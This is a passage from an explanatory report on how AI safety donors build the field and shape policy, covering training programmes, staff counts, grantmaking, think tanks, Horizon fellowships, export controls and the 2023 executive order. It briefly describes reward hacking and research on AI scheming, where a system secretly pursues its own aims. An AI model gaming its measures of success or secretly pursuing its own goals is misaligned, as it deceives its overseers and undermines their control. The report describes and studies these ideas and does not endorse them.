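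MATS could estimate its effect much better by comparing the later careers of applicants who barely got in with those of applicants who barely missed. The two groups should have similar abilities, so any large gap would mostly come from the programme. Each round produces well over 1,000 rejections, so there would be plenty of people to follow.

At least one course has a published baseline as well as a result. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, an index of forum posts, lists a June 2024 evaluation of the 2022 AI Alignment Course. According to the evaluation's title, the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. The course probably caused at most that rise of 32 percentage points, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, jobs in the field multiplied, and some participants would have entered the field without the course.

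### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese has tried to measure the field by listing its organisations and estimating how many full-time staff each has. His non-technical category includes policy, governance and advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

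The technical side has grown faster than McAleese expected. A curve he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 full-time technical staff in 2025, but he counted 620. Since 2010, the best fit is growth of 21% a year in staff and 24% in the number of organisations.

The individual entries are rough. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told him it had about 18 people on technical safety; he had listed 10. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he had counted there worked on the relevant topics. Readers also pointed out that he had missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do the work but don't call it AI safety.

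Part of the apparent growth in non-technical work may come from a longer list of organizations. The list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's social effects and do not exist mainly to prevent a catastrophe. But the number of researchers who name AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300, so the growth is real even if its size is uncertain. McAleese made his count in September 2025, before this year's large increase in funding, so the total is probably higher now.

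McAleese's figures also help to check the claims of training programmes. Two MATS cohorts of 100, with 80 people from each entering technical research, would supply 160 researchers a year, but the whole technical field grew by only about 100 a year between 2022 and 2025. Earlier cohorts were smaller, and some alumni work in teams that he did not count, but others must have been in the field already or replaced people who left. Adding up placements would therefore greatly overstate the field's growth. According to the essay on founders, the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year, far more slowly than applications to MATS.

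AI companies have been growing too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so safety researchers may well have become a smaller share of everyone working on AI.

### Calls for proposals, workshops, prizes and forums

New researchers need problems to work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. The earlier paper set out five problems, including "reward hacking", where a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. A student could start an experiment on reward hacking without first taking a position on human extinction.

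A call for proposals does something similar but also offers funding. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team concluded that the field had enough promising lines of research but was short of funding and people. It published a detailed list of research directions and invited applications. Coefficient Giving says this helped raise its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The growth had other causes, such as a larger budget, but a public list lets people without connections to a funder learn what it wants. By May 2026 the AI teams had closed one of their open calls so that staff could spend their time finding founders, and applicants who don't already know a grantmaker lost one way to apply.

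Workshops help mostly by introducing people to each other. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author attended a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22, says that the contacts and good impressions that helped MATS grow would have been hard to make without it. Shared offices in Berkeley and London serve a similar purpose, since grantmakers often visit them. A funder can learn more about someone from a week of conversations than from an application form, but only if that person was invited.

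Sometimes a funder only needs to pay for researchers' time. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching. Some of the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donor believed.

Prizes are open to more people, at least formally. In 2022 the Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis changed its mind about AI. The fund estimated that if someone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its potential. An entrant could win by persuading the fund to lower that figure to 7% or raise it to 35%. When the contest stalled, Open Philanthropy announced a smaller one, partly so that work already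 done on entries would not be wasted. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and prizes of $25,000 to $50,000.

A funder that pays people to attack its assumptions deserves some credit. But the funder also picks the judges, so entrants who want to win have to argue in terms those judges find persuasive. The *Most Important Century Writing Prize* offers $500 for responses to a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and an entry qualifies by reaching a score of 30 in votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the movement's own readers decide what counts as a good criticism. Prizes also suit people who can afford to work for months without pay.

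The forums are quicker and cheaper than any of these. A researcher can post a result on LessWrong, a site popular with people interested in rationality and AI, and get detailed comments within hours. The related AI Alignment Forum is harder to join because new members need "significant trust" from existing ones. They can earn it by posting good work on LessWrong, but the moderators say a professional job in alignment is not enough.

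### Which people are missing?

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI staff argued that the field was short of grantmakers rather than money. Dozens of donors hoped to give away tens of billions of dollars within a few years, but the staff wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would usually leave millions of dollars in an account for another year. They had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

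The former Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender who challenged the recruiting post also named five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a good organisation might be waiting for a review, or might have found new uses for money too soon after its last one. More staff would help with both. But the grantmaker added that some organisations were deliberately looking for other funders, and that others could spend more only on work below Coefficient Giving's bar. Hiring would not close those gaps, so the shortage of grantmakers explains only part of the unspent money.

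The job may also be harder to get than the appeal suggested. The grantmaker said some colleagues had come straight from university and soon directed large sums. Another commenter pointed out that they had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

*AI safety undervalues founders* places the main shortage in founders and training programmes instead. Its writer argues that researchers enjoy more status, better pay and easier access to the right offices, so people who could build an organisation are tempted to write papers instead. Guneyulasturker likewise reports a common belief that the training route is "over-optimized for researchers". People on all sides of this discussion tend to see the bottleneck in their own area of work, and the essay's writer, who runs a training programme, admits the conflict of interest and calls the piece "a lot of hot takes".

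Nobody has measured whether good founders become mediocre researchers. Almost half of the people in McAleese's count do non-technical work, and separate fellowships train people for government, so technical research isn't the only path. But many of the non-technical staff are researchers too, working on policy instead of machine learning. Coefficient Giving's use of scouts and a bounty to find founders is better evidence for the complaint, since the funder would hardly need either if the existing courses were producing founders.

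Faster growth could lower standards. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement around AI safety for that reason, and some grantmakers deliberately held young organisations back. The essay responds that later programmes such as MATS can stay selective however many people take the first course. That protects research quality, but it does not help people who were encouraged to take the course and then had nowhere to go.

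### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums of money. She told Hendrix they had wondered whether their study would still be worth doing if the community dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed, but the community kept growing, and the researchers' paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, came out in 2024.

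They use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows. They started with the FTX Future Fund's grantees and examined four places where the community forms its beliefs: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this descriptive work an ethnography, a study based on close observation of how a group lives and works. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, announced a separate project by the same researchers on what people who work on alignment actually do.

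Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student reads the recommended books, takes career advice from people who have read them, and then writes forum posts that help recruit the next student. Ahmed describes researchers who build on each other's posts quickly and without peer review because they feel the matter is urgent. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so they bring the community's moral convictions into public debate along with its factual claims.

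This matters partly because other people use the word "safety" differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes discrimination among the harms to prevent, with a Californian bill, SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI model could satisfy one but not the other. If legislators hear mostly from one community, they may adopt its definition without noticing that there are others.

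The study is most convincing as a description of how people enter the field and come to share ideas. It is weaker evidence that the field is unusual, because it doesn't compare the field with any other. Economists and bioethicists also have a canon, jargon and friends who review their papers. The study doesn't test whether the community's claims about AI are true.

Ahmed, like Bliss, is not a neutral observer. Bliss sympathized with the lawyers he observed, while Ahmed is a critic of the community and told Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency" about AI safety. Her paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors explained that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged authors from naming power as a problem. They may have been right about those reviewers, but critics of AI safety worry about a similar practice in that field,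 where like-minded authors check each other's papers.

### Is the field too closed?

Transformer's article makes a similar case, based on interviews with people in and around the field. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from a publication fairly close to the field.

Good evidence supports the charge that people in the field have close personal and financial ties. Funders, researchers and company employees live and work in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some share houses or are couples. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from both AI companies and funders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Most interviewees thought that colleagues handled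 conflicts of interest in good faith. Close ties were bound to form in a small field that everyone else ignored for years, but they still don't make its members better at judging their friends.

Disclosure would help. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down a project's links to effective altruism. Berger's note about his wife and Transformer's note about its funder show that not everyone does this.

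Critics also say that safety researchers avoid outside review. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a better defence: even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the AI models under study may be out of date. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly, and one major conference has had to condemn reviewers who hand the work to ChatGPT. Most of machine learning now relies on papers that nobody has formally reviewed, so safety research is less unusual in this than it seems. It is more unusual in using a forum, where standing depends on other members' approval, as a main place of publication.

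The most serious charge is groupthink. Transformer's best example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the subject ignore earlier work and rediscover its methods, a problem that comes from not talking to neighbouring fields. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its interpretability work, so researchers can change course, but the company made that decision, not the donors who had helped make the subject popular.

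Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, has drawn a similar warning. In 2025 a group of researchers compared it with experiments from 50 years earlier, in which scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers and already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics take the danger seriously but object to the standards of proof. Their criticism is a reason for outsiders to repeat the scheming experiments, but it does not show that the findings are wrong.

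There is less evidence that everyone in the field thinks alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) presents 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI system with the wrong goals taking control, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and found the experts split on many important questions. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but if everyone in it did think alike, an interviewer who knew the subject should not have met more opposition than expected.

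How much disagreement a field needs is partly a question of arithmetic. For numerical guesses, Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem gives

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses.

If the right answer is 10 and two experts both say 14, their average is off by 4. If one says 6 and the other says 14, each is still off by 4, but their average is right. So a field may gain from a newcomer who is somewhat less accurate, as long as that person makes different mistakes. But this result applies only to averages, and a grantmaker choosing between projects is not averaging opinions. Different opinions help the field only if the people who hold them can get funding.

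*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* responds to Ahmed and her colleagues by proposing a code of conduct. Researchers would have to share their data and code, document their work and let others verify it, so that people outside the community could challenge their results. This need not slow researchers down as much as publishing in a journal would. But checking requires skilled people and computing power, and at present Coefficient Giving would most likely pay for them. It also funds much of the research that would be checked.

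## How do funders bring experts and ideas into government?

Few people who understand advanced AI work for governments. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Existential-risk donors try to fill the gap by paying think tanks to work out policies in advance and paying specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Cruz has since accused some of those specialists of shaping policy to suit their backers.

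Much of the contact is on the public record in grant pages, job titles and testimony. Its effect is harder to establish because officials hear from many people and seldom say whose advice they took.

### From a grant to a government rule

An official who wants AI companies to report dangerous test results still has to know which companies a rule should cover, which results count and which existing law allows the government to ask for them. A funder can pay someone to answer those questions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, an open call on AI governance, sought policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and staff preferred applicants who worked with an established institution. They were willing to pay for a study that found a popular proposal unworkable. But every project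 had to relate to catastrophic risk, so a researcher who cared most about discrimination by today's AI systems would have needed another funder.

The finished proposal may then go unused for years. When a crisis or a new president makes the subject urgent, officials have little time to design a policy, so they tend to use proposals that already exist. Caleb Watney, who now runs US policy work at Coefficient Giving, calls this having "well-vetted ideas on the shelf".

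Somebody in the office also has to recognise a good proposal. Jason Matheny founded one of the think tanks described below and now runs another. In 2017 he told an effective altruism forum that even "fairly junior positions" in government could carry great influence, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. Junior staff often write the first draft of a memo and decide which expert to call. Donors therefore pay for fellowships that train specialists and help them find such jobs.

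Researchers outside government brief these staff, testify at hearings and comment on drafts, and much of this work does not count as lobbying. Once officials adopt a policy, an agency needs people to write the detailed rules and run the tests, and a funder can help supply those people too.

Donors can reasonably answer the complaint that outsiders should not do this work by saying that officials will otherwise get their expertise from industry. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that governments are so far behind on AI that they often "don't know what questions to ask". He concluded that they need AI companies' help more than ever. An independent specialist in the office could at least tell when a company's advice was self-serving.

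### The think tanks

Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave it $55 million before it opened and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Almost all of CSET's money came from that one funder. Its researchers study AI, computer chips and biotechnology as national security issues. One team studied how the United States, and its government in particular, could find enough AI engineers. In January 2021, CSET researcher Saif Khan published work on restricting China's access to the machines that make advanced chips.

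A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI already causes. CSET has probably influenced government at least as much through its staff as through its papers, since Matheny, Khan and others later worked in the Biden administration.

RAND is a much older think tank with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from government contracts. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and $10.5 million that October (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). Three more gifts followed: $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy (2024), $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's Technology and Security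 Policy Center, and $2.5 million listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These five gifts total $27 million. Politico also reported a $10 million grant for biosecurity in May 2023.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend each of the five gifts. He used them for a technology policy training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies, among other things. Holden Karnofsky recommended this kind of grant in 2016, one that backs a strong leader and sets few conditions. Such a grant makes it harder for the funder to dictate a particular finding, but the choice of leader matters a great deal.

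RAND has published results that did little to help the donors. In a January 2024 study, its researchers found that teams planning a biological attack did not do significantly better with the chatbots of the time than with the internet alone. This is some evidence for the RAND spokesperson's statement to Politico that strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis.

Open Philanthropy also made several grants to CNAS, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for government licences to develop advanced AI. CNAS told Politico that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money from a broad range of sources.

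Three smaller groups are closer to the movement's own concerns. One is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, which grew out of the research organisation Rethink Priorities and works on questions such as how to catch people who smuggle AI chips into China. Another is the Institute for Progress, which Watney co-founded in 2022. When Coefficient Giving announced that it had hired him, it credited the institute with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but gave no examples.

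The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London advises the British government on AI, biosecurity and managing extreme risks in general. Its 2021 report *Future Proof*, written with the philosopher Toby Ord, recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer. The government announced a similar post, a Head of Resilience, at the end of 2022. By then, the House of Lords committee on extreme risks had also recommended a chief risk officer, and COVID-19 had given ministers a strong reason to create such a post.

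### The Horizon fellowship

While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Remco Zwetsloot met people who had technical expertise but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy staff and teach them the basics of AI, he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). This problem led to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class, and Horizon then became a separate non-profit.

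Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and take a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They don't need policy experience. Successful applicants spend January to March learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, mostly online and part-time. They then choose which offices or think tanks to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Nearly all find a place, initially for six months or a year, and can stay for up to two years in total.

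In 2026, Horizon also launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster programme for people who can start almost immediately in the executive branch. Ogar (2026) lists the pay in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

| Fellowship and level | Usual full-time experience | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow (think tanks only) | under 3 years | $78,000 |
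| Horizon, fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 or more years | $190,000 or more |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | 2–6 or more years | $170,000–$200,000 or more |
| AI Rapid Response, senior fellow | 10–15 or more years | from $250,000 |

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The newer programme fits that principle less well, because its senior fellows earn well above the top of the federal government's main pay scale, roughly $200,000, and many would have to take a pay cut to stay in government. Horizon may care less about that in this case, because it wants experienced people to deal with urgent security problems.

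Horizon pays the fellows, and the host organisation directs their work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to cover salaries this way. A congressional office therefore has a strong reason to accept a fellow, since it gets a specialist at no cost to its own budget.

By 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni. When the Washington Examiner published a critical report in 2025, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to federal departments and to think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their work also varies more than the critics suggest. One fellow helped run the government's free COVID-19 test programme, and others have worked on auditing AI tools for equity.

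Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, but that includes policy jobs outside government. Like the placement rate for MATS, the AI safety training programme, the figure also doesn't show how many would have found such jobs anyway, since people who apply for a fellowship in Washington already want to work there. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, judged it too early to measure the effect on careers with confidence. The fellows it interviewed all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. They know their own plans best, but gratitude to Horizon may have influenced their answers.

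Horizon's funders are harder to identify now. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations run donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants without having to be named in public filings. The stated purpose of the larger grant is "health". Zwetsloot says that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies, but outsiders cannot check this from these filings.

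### What Politico found

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

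One of critics' two main charges was that Open Philanthropy's influence was partly hidden and came with a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board.

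Politico found fellows' biographies on Horizon's website, so the placements were not secret. But someone who met a fellow in a senator's office would have had to look up who paid the fellow's salary, and then who funded Horizon.

An email from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, is better evidence of concealment. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift, he sent a detailed proposal for AI licensing to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not final. That may be true, but Alstott had already shared the draft with many congressional staff while trying to keep it from the public.

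Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct anyone to a particular office. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not ask for a particular worldview. Such a preference is much weaker than a test of belief, but applicants would have noticed it.

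Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow there was helping with his licensing plan, and Senator Mike Rounds's office did not respond.

Zwetsloot and Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional fellows, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The practice is indeed common. But Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists both organisations as Horizon grantees, so their programmes are no longer entirely separate from Horizon's.

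Critics also accused the donors of diverting attention from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would take up AI only once and would focus on speculative risks when it did. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

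President Biden's executive order on AI, issued less than three weeks later, covered discrimination, fraud and the displacement of workers as well as dangerous AI models. This supports Hiday's point, at least for the White House, but it offers little evidence about Congress, where time is scarcer.

Raji also thought that licences would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for them. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", which weakens the suggestion that the donors backed licences to protect their investment in Anthropic. Levine argued that such rules would burden large companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Congress never passed the licensing plan.

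### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. The movement is linked to the policy mainly through CSET. Khan published his research on chipmaking equipment in 2021 and later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, became a White House adviser. The news site Semafor has called him one of the "key architects" of the Biden administration's chip controls.

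The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described government papers about Buchanan's appointment, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary and benefits. Unlike in a Horizon fellowship, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, according to the same documents, so taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his White House work.

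The newspaper's case for a conflict of interest is less direct. Moskovitz was the main source of Open Philanthropy's money and a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the export controls. Cruz complained in 2024 that AI fellows were serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

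The financial motive for the 2022 rule looks weak because Anthropic had no product on sale at the time. The newspaper acknowledges that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, as donors often choose people who already agree with them. The donors could still have had influence, since their money helped such people build the reputations that got them hired.

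Nobody has shown that the controls depended on CSET. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Security officials had their own reasons to go further. CSET's research and former staff are more likely to have influenced which chips and machines the controls covered than whether the government imposed them.

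Matheny has directly claimed influence, but over later decisions. In October 2023 he told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. Lazzaro (2023) noted that month, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the administration was preparing to close loopholes in the original rule. Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND six months after the 2022 rule, so the gift could have influenced only the revision. Matheny, as RAND's chief executive, was also describing its achievements to its own staff.

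Horizon fellows have worked on export controls too. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. The Washington Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation drives each fellow's work. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

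### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) traced some of the order to RAND and described a wave of concern inside the think tank. Citing Politico's reporting, Cruz wrote in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4.

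RAND does not deny contributing to the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported Hiday's reply that RAND exists to research important subjects and share what it finds. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. At the October 2023 meeting, Matheny had claimed that RAND's work informed "a key executive action" due the following week. His claim and the spokesperson's are compatible if his staff did the work without him.

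The dispute is therefore about who proposed which provisions. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation argued that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, rather than just helping the administration write down its own priorities, and had become an "influence operation".

Cruz noted that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel that September. The match suggests influence, but Alstott may have recommended measures he knew the White House was already preparing. In July 2023, before he testified, the White House had persuaded seven leading AI companies to promise outside testing and to share information about risks, so the general idea was already in place. RAND probably affected the details of the reporting rule, but outsiders can't tell how much without the drafts.

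Cruz's letter contains accusations and requests for documents, not the findings of an inquiry. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it has never been. He also described Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Much of the rest of the letter concerns alleged censorship on social media.

The order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it and suggested that Congress consider permanent legislation.

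### The UK AI Safety Institute

The British government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. He had invested in Anthropic and written a newspaper essay that April about the danger of a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce's early partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and the team that later became METR. In October 2023 Politico reported that researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the next month.

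These ties show who did the work once ministers had decided on it. There is much less evidence that donors caused the decision. ChatGPT had made AI a leading political subject, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. He also wanted Britain to take the lead internationally. The donors' earlier spending probably helped most by making suitable researchers available in 2023, when a government that wanted to test AI models for catastrophic risks had few other people to ask.

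### What changed under Trump

The movement lost some of its policies when Trump returned to office. His administration rescinded the executive order and a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Washington Examiner does not name the rule, so readers could think he had abolished the October 2022 controls, which remained in place when he withdrew the later rule.

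RAND adapted its work to the new administration. A spokesperson told Fox News that much of its analysis now concerned parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres, energy and AI testing. The spokesperson also said existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. In the same article, an unnamed former defence official accused Matheny of placing people who shared his fears in government and its contractors. Matheny's 2017 speech shows that he wanted more effective altruists in such jobs. In response to the accusation, RAND said that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

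Horizon kept placing people in government, and Rutgers lists the White House and the Department of War (Trump's new name for the Department of Defense) among the places where Horizon fellows have worked. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised an August 2026 workshop on AI careers, co-hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, with meetings with administration officials. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes its three-month Washington fellowship as bipartisan in *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. A programme that supplies people can survive a change of government more easily than an executive order can, but those people may then help carry out policies that the donors dislike.

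The accusations have continued. In September 2026, the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Critics can make this charge against almost any group that Coefficient Giving funds, because Moskovitz has been a major donor to such organisations and an investor in Anthropic.

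Coefficient Giving decided in July 2026 to give US AI policy its own team, which suggests that it wants broader political reach. Before he co-founded the Institute for Progress, Watney worked at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and at two free-market organisations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. Muehlhauser, who had recommended several of the gifts to RAND, helped recruit him. Watney also oversees government relations and is hiring what Coefficient Giving calls "policy entrepreneurs" as well as grantmakers.

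The funder closed its open call on AI governance in January 2026, so its own staff now have more say in which ideas to develop. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety policy in Washington already consists of a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow set of tactics. He expects employees of AI companies to bring far more money into the field after their companies go public, and warns that directing it to those few groups would provoke a forceful backlash.

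## How does the money enter lawmaking and elections?

Specialists inside government can shape a rule once politicians want one. To get laws passed over AI companies' opposition, the movement's donors have also paid for lobbying, and since 2022 some have spent heavily on elections. Their best-known legislative campaign was in California, where a strict bill failed in 2024 and a much weaker one passed in 2025.

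### SB 1047

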